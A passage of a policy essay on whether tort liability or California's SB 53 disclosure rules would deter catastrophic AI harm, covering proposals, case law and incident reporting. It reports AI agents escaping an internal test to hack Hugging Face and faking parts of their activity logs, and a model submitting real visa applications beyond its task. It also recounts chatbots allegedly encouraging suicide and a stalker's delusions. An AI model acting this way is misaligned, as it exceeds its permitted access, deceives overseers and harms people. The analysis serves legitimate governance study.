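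This evidence is about company structure, not accidents. The number of small firms can grow for many reasons, and a regression across industries can't rule out all of them. But Ringleb and Wiggins linked the change to risky sectors in particular, which fits the theory.

Other research found that liability reduced accidents. Alberini and Austin's *Accidents Waiting to Happen* used differences among states, and changes over time, in laws that made polluters pay for cleaning up hazardous waste. Some states imposed strict liability and others didn't. After allowing for the possibility that states with bad pollution records were more likely to adopt tough laws, the study found that strict liability reduced both the number and the severity of accidental releases. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialized in riskier processes, but their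 number had not necessarily grown, so the study only partly supports Ringleb and Wiggins.

Chemical spills are common enough for economists to count, but nobody has comparable data on catastrophes, for AI or anything else. The pollution study is a good reason to expect strict liability to reduce the ordinary accidents of AI agents, but it is much weaker evidence about an accident that would bankrupt the company.

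A tiny shell company can't afford to train a frontier model alone. But a large developer could put its most dangerous model in a subsidiary, or license it to a small firm that sells hacking agents. A liability law would have to disregard such arrangements, as SB 1047 would have done.

### What victims would have to prove

A developer that could pay damages might still avoid liability if the victims couldn't prove their case. Suppose a terrorist group uses a model to help design a pathogen that kills 10,000 people.

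The families would first have to show that the developer owed them a duty to guard against someone else's crime. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 guide that Ramakrishnan wrote with Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, finds that developers face substantial liability exposure over misuse, but that courts' treatment of it is uncertain and may vary by state. One precedent that favors the families is *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which arose from the 2001 anthrax letters. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory had a duty to protect the public against the theft and criminal use of its anthrax. The case closely resembles the theft of a model's weights, but it is a less obvious match for a customer who talks a chatbot into helping.

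The families would then have to prove that the model made a difference. The group may have had a trained virologist, old textbooks and three other chatbots. If its members are dead or in hiding, nobody may ever know which of these mattered.

In a negligence case, the families must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the deaths. If the developer skipped a test, they would have to argue that the test would have exposed the danger, that the developer would have responded with a safeguard, and that the safeguard would have stopped this group. Gabriel Weil, the law professor who warned that current law might hold nobody responsible for a rogue agent, treats this as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat the claims of a whole class of deserving victims. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal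 appeals court let the factfinder infer that a drug overdose had caused an injury, since the overdose was wrongful precisely because it raised the risk of that kind of injury.

Under either rule, victims would still have to show which model the terrorists used. Ramakrishnan notes that this creates a perverse incentive. A developer that serves its model over the internet can keep records of who used it, while one that releases the weights may leave victims with no way to trace the attack to its model, so the more dangerous form of release can carry less legal risk.

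Foreseeability is less of an obstacle than it sounds for pathogens and cyberattacks, because developers test for these dangers and write about them, and SB 53 names them. It matters more if a model does something nobody predicted. Weil argues that a negligence claim would then fail, since a court couldn't identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. But releasing the model can itself be careless. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which Pennsylvania's highest court said that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use. Ramakrishnan seems to have the better legal argument, but a jury would have to decide that one of the world's most valuable products should never have gone on sale.

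According to a 2024 Lawfare article by Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, negligence law already covers victims who were never the developer's customers, because a company owes a duty of care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk. But if an attack on the power grid closed 10,000 shops for a month without damaging them, most of the owners would struggle to win any compensation, because they would have lost only money.

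Bystanders, such as people who catch an engineered disease, also have no commercial leverage because they aren't customers of the AI company. Trout observes that customers can punish a company for dangerous products by going elsewhere, so the market provides some of the deterrence that liability would otherwise have to provide.

The last obstacle is that the worst catastrophes might leave no working courts. Nobody could then sue the developer, so the prospect of damages gives it no reason to fear such a catastrophe more than ordinary bankruptcy. After a smaller disaster, the government might bail the developer out, and Trout lists bailouts among the things that can weaken a company's incentives.

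### Weil's proposal

Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters that nobody could compensate. Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for that risk earlier, while they have money and the courts still exist.

The plan starts with strict liability, which the law already applies to abnormally dangerous activities. These are uncommon activities that remain risky even when people are careful. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and puts training frontier AI in the same class.

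Weil's more original idea is to award punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. The developer with $50 billion in assets ignores $950 million of the $1 billion expected loss, because no court could collect that part. Suppose the weakness behind the catastrophic risk also has a 1-in-10 chance of causing a minor incident, in which an agent breaks into a hospital's computers and does $10 million in damage before someone stops it. If the court added $9.5 billion in punitive damages to the hospital's award, the developer's expected liability would rise by a tenth of that, or $950 million. Its total expected liability would then be about $1 billion, so it would be willing to pay $200 million for a safeguard that prevented both events.

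The third part is compulsory liability insurance. Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026) announced a talk proposing that the required cover grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. An insurer with billions at stake would want to see test results before setting a premium, and a developer that couldn't find affordable cover might have to delay.

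This answer to the judgment-proof problem explains why Weil wants liability at the center of AI governance. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) responded to the Lawfare article, which had given tort law a supporting role until proper regulation arrived. In Weil's view, liability directly addresses the basic problem, which is that developers create risks that other people bear.

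### Where the proposal runs into trouble

The punitive damages depend on the probability of the catastrophe, which nobody knows. If the jury in the hospital case underestimated it by a factor of ten, it might award $950 million instead of $9.5 billion. The developer's expected liability would then be about $145 million, so the developer wouldn't buy the safeguard. Experts disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe by far more than a factor of ten. A regulator would face the same uncertainty, but it could require the safeguard without putting an exact dollar value on the risk.

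Developers might also prevent the incidents that bring punitive damages without preventing the disaster. Suppose a $20 million patch stops agents from breaking into hospitals but does nothing about the catastrophic risk. The developer would save $950 million in expected liability, and there would be no break-ins to warn everyone else of that risk. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of the proposal. The suggested remedy is to award more when reducing the smaller harm would also tend to reduce the larger one, and less when it wouldn't. That is right in principle, but the jury would then have to guess a second number, for how closely the two risks are linked.

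Such punitive awards may also be unconstitutional. The one in the hospital case is 950 times the actual damage, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit multiple would be acceptable. The Court has allowed courts to consider harm that might have happened, which supports Weil's argument. But in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it held that a jury can't punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, who would include nearly all the potential victims of an AI catastrophe.

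American courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference. Weil's version would apply even to a careful developer, so it would need a big change in the law. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that these proposals are controversial, though it says most critics question the catastrophic risk or the proposals' political feasibility rather than their merits.

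Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on the merits because it makes a developer pay for harm done with its model but gives it no credit for benefits to third parties. A downloadable model that finds software flaws might help a few criminals and many more defenders. Under strict liability, the developer might keep it private even if releasing it would make the world safer, whereas a court applying a negligence standard could weigh both effects. This is a good argument for hacking tools, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. It is weaker for pathogens, because hospitals can't remove patients' vulnerability to a disease the way defenders can patch software.

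Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, adds that strict liability would make people pay twice for insurance, once for their own health cover and again through higher prices for AI. This matters less for catastrophes than for everyday injuries. Trout notes that existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so there is little cover to duplicate.

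Some of these problems have partial remedies. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures consider extra damages against a developer that failed to investigate a harm or hire independent evaluators. They could also make its directors and officers personally liable after a catastrophe. An executive's fortune wouldn't compensate many victims, but the threat of losing it might make executives more careful than the threat of corporate bankruptcy would. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough. In 2024 Ramakrishnan argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature. By 2026 dangerous capabilities were emerging, and Ramakrishnan now considers advance regulation urgent.

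### Insurance and the nuclear precedent

Compulsory insurance works only if companies are also liable for harm. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point to a California working group that had suggested insurance might be enough on its own. A company that would owe its victims nothing has no losses to insure, and an insurer has no reason to inspect it.

Insurance can't close the gap between $50 billion and $1 trillion either, if $20 billion is about the most that private insurers will provide. For large developers, Trout expects the benefit to come instead from insurers who could fund safety research that no single company wants to pay for and correct the optimism of founders who think their own model is the safe one. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because someone else pays for their mistakes. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability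 and Insurance*, are pessimistic, based on the record of cybersecurity.

Trout replies that the design of the requirement matters. A broad requirement to carry AI insurance would mostly cover small accidents that developers already have reason to avoid. Trout would limit the requirement to catastrophes and encourage the major developers to form a specialized insurer, preferably jointly owned. A developer couldn't satisfy the requirement by insuring itself through a company it wholly owned. Trout's employer sells AI insurance, which is a possible conflict of interest, although this plan would give the most important business to a new monopoly.

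The model for such schemes is the Price-Anderson Act, which Congress passed in 1957 because companies wouldn't build nuclear reactors while one accident could ruin them. It originally combined $60 million in private insurance with $500 million from the federal government, and capped liability at the total. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Act's main features as strict liability for the reactor's operator, a mixture of private and public insurance, and a federal backstop. Victims can claim against the operator without working out which supplier made the faulty part.

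The modern version has two layers. Each site carries about $500 million in private insurance. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator in the country must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Congress would decide what to do about any further loss. Because one operator's accident can cost all its competitors money, operators have a reason to care about each other's safety.

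*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), an earlier paper by Trout, presents this as a precedent for AI. If five frontier developers each had to contribute $10 billion after any one of them caused a disaster, victims could draw on $50 billion. That would be only 5 percent of $1 trillion, but each company would have a strong reason to check whether the other four were being reckless.

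The comparison has limits. Insurers know what counts as a reactor accident, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident". The liability cap also protects the industry from the largest losses, which matter most here. And Price-Anderson has never had to keep reactors safe by itself, because a federal commission licenses them, stations inspectors at them and can shut them down. A Price-Anderson Act for AI without a regulator would leave out the more important part of the nuclear system. *Catastrophic Liability*, which also borrows from nuclear law, calls for developers to document their safety work in addition to being liable for damages, partly because outsiders otherwise can't establish who is liable.

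### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published in July 2026 for states to adopt, is the purest version of the liability approach. It declares that developing, training and releasing frontier models are abnormally dangerous activities, so victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove negligence or a defect.

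Catastrophic harm means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths;
- substantial injury or illness in at least 500 people;
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure;
- more than $1 billion in property damage.

Deaths, injuries and property damage can add up over 12 months, so fifty $30 million ransomware attacks in that period would count. SB 53 probably wouldn't cover them.

The bill addresses several ways developers might avoid liability. A company that actually manages a frontier developer counts as one too, so a parent company couldn't easily shield itself with the kind of subsidiary that worried Ringleb and Wiggins. If several frontier developers contributed to a model, victims could collect full damages from any of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Contracts that pass the cost to customers would be void. A developer couldn't defend itself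 by arguing that its model acted on its own. If it released the model's weights, it would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that followed, including one caused by an altered copy.

Causation remains difficult because the bill covers harm "caused by" a model but, unlike SB 1047, doesn't specify whether that includes a crime that a model helped a human commit. The Future of Life Institute clearly means to include such crimes, since its summary gives help with a bioweapon as an example. But a defense lawyer would argue that the terrorists caused the deaths, so a state adopting the bill should settle the question in the text.

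The bill also doesn't require developers to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets. It would improve on current law for a catastrophe costing $5 billion or $20 billion, which a large developer could pay. But if the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the developer with $50 billion in assets would still refuse the $200 million safeguard. It might even have less reason to be careful than under negligence, if Ramakrishnan is right about companies facing bankruptcy.

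An agent that broke into one hospital and did $10 million in damage would usually fall below the bill's thresholds, so the near misses that Weil's plan depends on would bring no extra liability. Developers would face the new rule only after a disaster. The attorney general could seek injunctions and penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no limit if critical infrastructure was involved. But the bill doesn't forbid any conduct or require any precaution, so an attorney general who learned that a developer was about to release a dangerous model would have trouble identifying a violation for a court to stop.

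## Would disclosure duties and fines prevent a catastrophe?

Disclosure laws avoid most of the obstacles that victims would face in court, but a published document reduces risk only if it leads someone to act differently. That could be the developer, a state official, an employee, or someone who does business with the developer.

### How disclosure could reduce risk

A framework can bind the developer that wrote it, because the attorney general can seek a fine for a broken promise. This works only if the promise is specific enough to break, someone outside the company can tell when it is broken, and breaking it costs more than keeping it. Because SB 53 lets a company rewrite its framework and justify the change up to 30 days later, the company may drop even a firm promise once keeping it becomes expensive.

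Incident reports could give officials early warnings to act on. If three developers each reported that a model had tried to disable its monitoring, the state might recognize a pattern that each company had taken for a fluke. But this works only if the duty to report applies before anyone gets hurt, and most of SB 53's incident categories apply only afterward. The 15-day reporting deadline also runs from discovery, so a company with poor monitoring can report an incident long after it happens, or never, without missing the deadline. OpenAI says it learned that its agents had attacked Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's complaint. Even when a report arrives early enough, the Office of Emergency Services can pass it to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency, but SB 53 gives the office no power to stop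 a model.

Employees may be the only people who can expose a breach that leaves no public trace, such as an invented test result. Whistleblower protection works only if they know about it and trust it, and if the attorney general acts on their tips in time. Under the statutory text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a frontier developer's risk staff can report a catastrophic danger from any of its general-purpose models, including one below the 10^26 threshold. A judge deciding whether to block a dismissal must also consider whether it would deter other risk staff from reporting. These provisions help risk staff but not other employees.

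The remaining possibility is that investors, customers and rivals read the documents and put pressure on careless developers. They would need to be able to compare companies' frameworks and have a reason to care. A bank choosing a coding model has good reason to ask whether it leaks customer data, but little reason to pay extra for one that refuses to help terrorists. Investors have more at stake because a catastrophe could wipe out their shares. But they can't lose more than they invested, so, like a judgment-proof company, they have reason to ignore the largest losses. Rivals may copy a good safeguard, but they may also drop one after reading that a competitor has.

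### The fine as a price

A developer can treat the fine as the price of breaking its framework. The expected price is the chance that the attorney general proves the breach, multiplied by the number of violations and the fine for each. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, it comes to this:

| Chance that the state proves the breach | 1 violation | 3 violations | 30 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
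| 10% | $100,000 | $300,000 | $3 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $1.5 million | $15 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $3 million | $30 million |

The figures in the last column apply only if a court counts each day of a month-long breach separately, which the act doesn't clearly allow. All the figures are maximums, since the amount depends on how serious the violation was.

Suppose the framework promises a two-week test before each release, and a new model is expected to raise the company's revenue by 10 percent. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the smallest that could face the fine, waiting two weeks costs about $1.9 million in sales, and skipping the test would be cheaper in five of the table's nine cases. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the wait costs about $77 million, and skipping the test is cheaper in all nine. Lost sales overstate the cost, because some customers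 would buy two weeks later. But even if only half the money is lost, the larger developer saves more by skipping the test than the highest fine in the table.

New York's fines will help a little from January 2027, when three violations could cost a company up to $10 million across the two states. Fines that large would deter the smaller company if it thought it had more than about a one-in-five chance of paying them, but they are only about an eighth of what the larger company saves.

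Lying can also lower a company's expected fine. A company that skips the test and admits it in its transparency report commits one violation, in plain view, and risks a $1 million fine. A company that skips the test and claims to have run it commits two violations and risks $2 million. If the chance of exposure is 20 percent, its expected fine is only $400,000, and lying has the higher expected fine only when that chance exceeds 50 percent. A court could correct this by fining the honest company much less, which the act allows. Whistleblower protection matters partly because it raises the chance of exposure.

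The fine also bears no relation to the possible harm. If skipping a test added a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected harm would be $1 billion. A state that caught one in ten such breaches would have to fine the developer $10 billion for each one it caught to make the developer account for that harm. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million, one ten-thousandth of that amount.

Large developers may still obey the law even if the fines are small. Companies follow many such rules because their lawyers insist on it and their executives don't want headlines about broken safety promises. But if those are the reasons they comply, compliance depends mostly on publicity rather than on the fines.

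### Evidence from mines and chemical plants

American mines offer some evidence that publicity can make dangerous work safer. The 2010 Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, requires mine owners registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in their financial reports. Those records were already public, as Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* explains, so researchers could measure the effect of putting them in front of investors.

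Christensen, Floyd and colleagues compared mines whose owners had to make these disclosures with mines whose owners didn't. The disclosures were associated with a fall of about 11 percent in both safety citations and injuries. In a working-paper version, which examined 151 SEC-registered owners, citations per hour of inspection fell by about 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, according to Woody's *Academics Assess Benefits of Disclosure as Tool for Social Change*. The mines also became less productive, which suggests that working practices did change.

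Investors seem to have paid attention. *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, another version of the study, reports that a company's value fell by an average of 0.39 percent when it disclosed an imminent-danger order, which inspectors issue to get miners out of an area that could kill them. The same percentage of a $500 billion AI developer would be almost $2 billion, far more than SB 53's fines. Hoefer (2026) notes in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that Anthropic filed for a public share offering in October 2026. Ordinary shareholders may therefore soon have a reason to read its safety documents.

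This comparison calls for caution. The mining rule followed the Upper Big Branch explosion of April 2010, which killed 29 miners at a mine with a listed owner, and other listed owners may have improved safety afterward even without the rule. The study also counted ordinary citations and injuries, so it provides little evidence about explosions.

The biggest difference is that a mining company's report gives shareholders the findings of federal inspectors, while an AI framework contains what the company chose to write. The inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year and write the citations.

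The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to SB 53 in this respect. Congress created it in 1986, two years after a gas leak killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The 1986 law requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, but it doesn't limit the amount. Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the reporting companies lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day in June 1989 when the government published the first figures. Konar and Cohen found in *Information as Regulation* (1997) that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

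Those emissions were self-reported, however. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (De Marchi and Hamilton, 2006) compared the factories' figures with government air monitor readings and found that the monitors didn't always show the large drops that companies had reported. Even so, the inventory has two advantages over SB 53. Factories all report in pounds, so a newspaper can rank the worst polluters in a county, and outsiders can check the reports against the air monitors. Frontier developers each define their own risk levels, and outsiders have no comparable instrument for measuring the danger of an unreleased model.

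### Complying with a weak framework

The main objection to SB 53 is that a company can obey it while doing very little. Company B did so by promising only to weigh the risk of a biological attack against a model's benefits. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that under the act, companies basically have to adopt "a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

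The duty to comply with their own frameworks might even lead developers to weaken them. Specific promises now carry more legal risk than vague ones, so a cautious lawyer will want to change "we will not release" to "we will consider".

Even a strong framework may go unenforced. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the act has no systematic way to verify compliance. It also quotes Governor Newsom's remark that the bill "does a little, not enough."

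Supporters of SB 53 reply that officials need information before they can set good standards. This argument comes largely from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047. According to Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint*, the experts found that AI developers disclosed too little about their training data, their safety evaluations, how they reduced risks, and what their models did once in use. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) adds that the experts wanted legislators to prioritize public transparency as the best way to hold developers accountable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the experts' recommendations.

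The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to putting SB 53 into practice, calls the underlying problem an "evidence dilemma". If a legislature acts too early, it may lock in rules that don't work, and if it waits for proof, the harm may come first. A law that makes companies disclose what they know lets the state act now and learn enough to write better rules later. (Several of the guide's contributors have changed jobs since working on it, with one moving to California's Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic.)

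This is a good defense of leaving the risk thresholds open, because in 2025 nobody could have said with much confidence which test score should stop a release, and a number written into a statute would have become outdated. The same argument is a poor defense of the incident rules. Officials don't need new science to require a report when someone steals a model's weights, and reports of near misses would provide the very evidence needed to address the dilemma. The legislature limited most reports to incidents that had already hurt someone, which excluded much of the information that was supposed to justify its light regulation. SB 53 also does little to fulfill the "verify" half of the motto, since it requires no outside audit and gives no official the power to inspect a developer.

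California has moved beyond disclosure alone faster than skeptics might have expected. In November 2026, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, Governor Newsom announced recommendations that include baseline standards and independent testing throughout training and deployment. They would also let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Newsom had already signed laws setting up a framework for independent verification organizations and a state registry of AI auditors. Supporters of the expert report had roughly this sequence in mind. However, the announcement cites dozens of recent escapes and attacks by AI models as the reason for acting, and the state doesn't appear to have learned of the most important ones through SB 53.

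### SB 53's first year

Anthropic published a framework written for the new law in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026. It covers the risks of hacking, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI calls its older Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

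Independent assessments of these documents are scarce. One is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, which rates nine AI companies. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a recent edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if they approached certain red lines. Companies may promise less when their promises are binding, but competition among the four could also explain the change, so the finding doesn't show that SB 53 caused it.

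#### The complaints against OpenAI

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking the law several times. Its first complaint concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026. OpenAI had rated the model "high" for cybersecurity risk, and its framework required models with that rating to have special safeguards against deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI hadn't put them in place. According to Nolan, OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one couldn't. The company conceded that its framework was ambiguous. It also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and was relying on substitute tests.

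If a court heard the case, the outcome would depend largely on how it read one passage of OpenAI's document. SB 53 has no rule for interpreting ambiguous promises. OpenAI explained its reading in the safety report released with the model. If courts accept such explanations, a company could soften its framework on release day without publishing a modified version or justifying the change. A court could prevent this by reading ambiguities against the company that wrote them, as courts often do with contracts.

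The later, simpler accusations concern OpenAI's new framework, in which the company says it will place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of the four kinds of risk. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published no tiers for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI did assess GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for hacking. But the Midas Project says the older framework has no assessment for loss of control, the danger OpenAI's escaped agents had just demonstrated.

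This looks like the stronger complaint. OpenAI seems to have either broken its own framework, if it never assigned the tiers, or left required results out of its transparency reports, if it assigned them but didn't publish them. Its best defense is probably that the older framework's assessments satisfy the newer one, and OpenAI describes the newer document as an explanation of how its existing practices meet legal requirements. That defense is harder to make for loss of control. OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53.

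The attorney general's office told Nolan in February that it couldn't confirm or deny any investigation, and it has not publicly confirmed any of the Midas Project's allegations since. If the office proved one violation for each of the three later releases, the maximum penalty would be $3 million. The Midas Project could bring this complaint only because OpenAI had promised something as checkable as a numbered tier.

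#### The incidents that the state didn't have to hear about

SB 53's reporting rules failed to cover their first major incident, in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal test and hacked Hugging Face. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a mandatory report, according to Mission Local. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the act.

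Snow was probably right about the categories that require injury, since nobody was hurt. The deception category, which doesn't require harm, is less clear. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in late August, after the hearing, that OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The act's exclusion for tests covers only those designed to provoke deception, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI had to report the incident, although KQED says that the act expressly excludes this kind of test. The lawyer would still have to show that the deception revealed a materially higher catastrophic risk. The Office of Emergency Services has since said only that the act isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

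Outsiders learned what happened because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to tell them. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. Senator Scott Wiener believes that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. That seems plausible, because companies would have had to report a model acting on its own if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. The bill would also have given the state an annual audit from 2026, paid for by the company but not limited to the 18 days OpenAI chose.

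Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own breakouts within days. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model meant to fill in a practice copy of a government form had found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Hoefer reports that Anthropic itself told the government about this. Nobody outside the companies knows how many similar incidents went unreported.

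In August 2026, OpenAI proposed extending California's SB 53 to models in training and evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). Under the proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. This would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but apparently not the theft of a model's weights by outsiders or an escape that exposed no other organization's confidential information. The visa applications might not be covered either, since the State Department said its systems were never compromised.

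GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief, goes much further, recommending that developers report near misses as well as accidents, including those during training, testing and internal use. Serious cases would get an independent investigation, for which developers would have to preserve specified data. The brief also suggests trying legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. This would help because, under SB 53's fines, hiding a breach can be cheaper than admitting it.

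The first official summaries are due from January 2027. The Office of Emergency Services will report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general will report on tips from protected employees. Both must combine the cases and remove names, so readers won't know which developer had a problem. If the first incident summary lists few incidents or none, readers also won't know whether the companies had a safe 2026 or whether the definition of a critical safety incident left out what went wrong.

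## How have the two approaches fared in actual cases?

People who sue AI developers have had to rely on older law. None of the federal liability bills has passed, and California has brought no publicly known case under SB 53. Most of the suits so far concern chatbots. But in autumn 2026 a nonprofit and the state of California each sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, an incident much closer to the dangers the state laws address.

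### Garcia, Raine and the meaning of "product"

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI, in a Florida federal court in October 2024. Her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide after months of conversations with one of the app's characters. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and deceptive trade practices. She also sued the company's founders and Google, which she accused of helping to build the technology.

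The defendants asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the app wasn't a product and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. Strict product liability applies only to products, and American courts have generally refused to treat the contents of a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and a federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim against the publisher.

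In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway ruled that Character.AI was a product where Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app, such as its failure to check users' ages, rather than the ideas its characters expressed. She wasn't prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, and she let most of the claims proceed.

Conway's distinction would be hard to apply if a model helped someone make a weapon. The victims would say the defect was a missing filter, which is part of the design. The developer would say their complaint, like the mushroom hunters', was really about information. Conway's ruling helps the victims, but it is one trial judge's decision on an early motion, and no other judge has to follow it. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with Character Technologies and Google in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling and no jury decided whether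 the app was defective.

*Raine v. OpenAI* raises similar claims in a California state court. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Their claims include strict liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn, as well as wrongful death and violation of California's unfair competition law. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, blaming Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and saying the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The case doesn't appear to have reached a verdict.

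OpenAI responded to the pressure before any court had ruled. Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI's Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025) reports that about a month after a suit over a teenager's suicide (almost certainly *Raine*), Attorney General Bonta thought OpenAI was working urgently on changes to ChatGPT. Bonta had also raised the matter with Altman directly, so the lawsuit may not have been the only cause.

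Other plaintiffs have since brought similar claims. The complaint in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026) lists the same four strict-liability and negligence claims as *Raine*. In another suit, the plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of practicing psychotherapy without a license. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) describes the theories in these cases as untested.

Under the Future of Life Institute's model bill, plaintiffs would not have to argue that an AI system is a product after a catastrophe, because the bill imposes strict liability for an activity. A family like Garcia's, whose case does not involve a catastrophe, would still have to win that argument.

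### The limits of chatbot cases as evidence

*Garcia* shows that a person can get a claim over an individual injury past the first serious obstacle and obtain a settlement without any new AI statute. It provides little evidence about catastrophes, where almost every fact that made the case manageable would be missing. There was one victim, who had used the product himself, the conversations left a written record, and the family knew which company to sue. The defendants included Google, which could easily cover the settlement, so the case is no evidence of how a startup would behave if it faced a $1 trillion loss.

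Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a case brought by a woman under the name Jane Doe. She says that ChatGPT fed her stalker's delusions and helped him plan violence. Police eventually arrested him, and prosecutors charged him with four felonies. Doe is suing OpenAI for negligence, defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, although her stalker was the one using ChatGPT.

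If Doe wins, her case will be a useful precedent for victims of other people's misuse. But Doe says she had already reported this user to OpenAI, which called her report "extremely serious and troubling" and then did nothing to restrict his account. A warning about a named person makes it much easier to argue that OpenAI owed her a duty. If a terrorist infected thousands of strangers, nobody would have sent OpenAI such a warning on their behalf.

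### Florida's suit over ChatGPT

States can sue over the same conduct without waiting for each victim to hire a lawyer. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman on June 1, 2026. He accuses them of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while hiding serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*).

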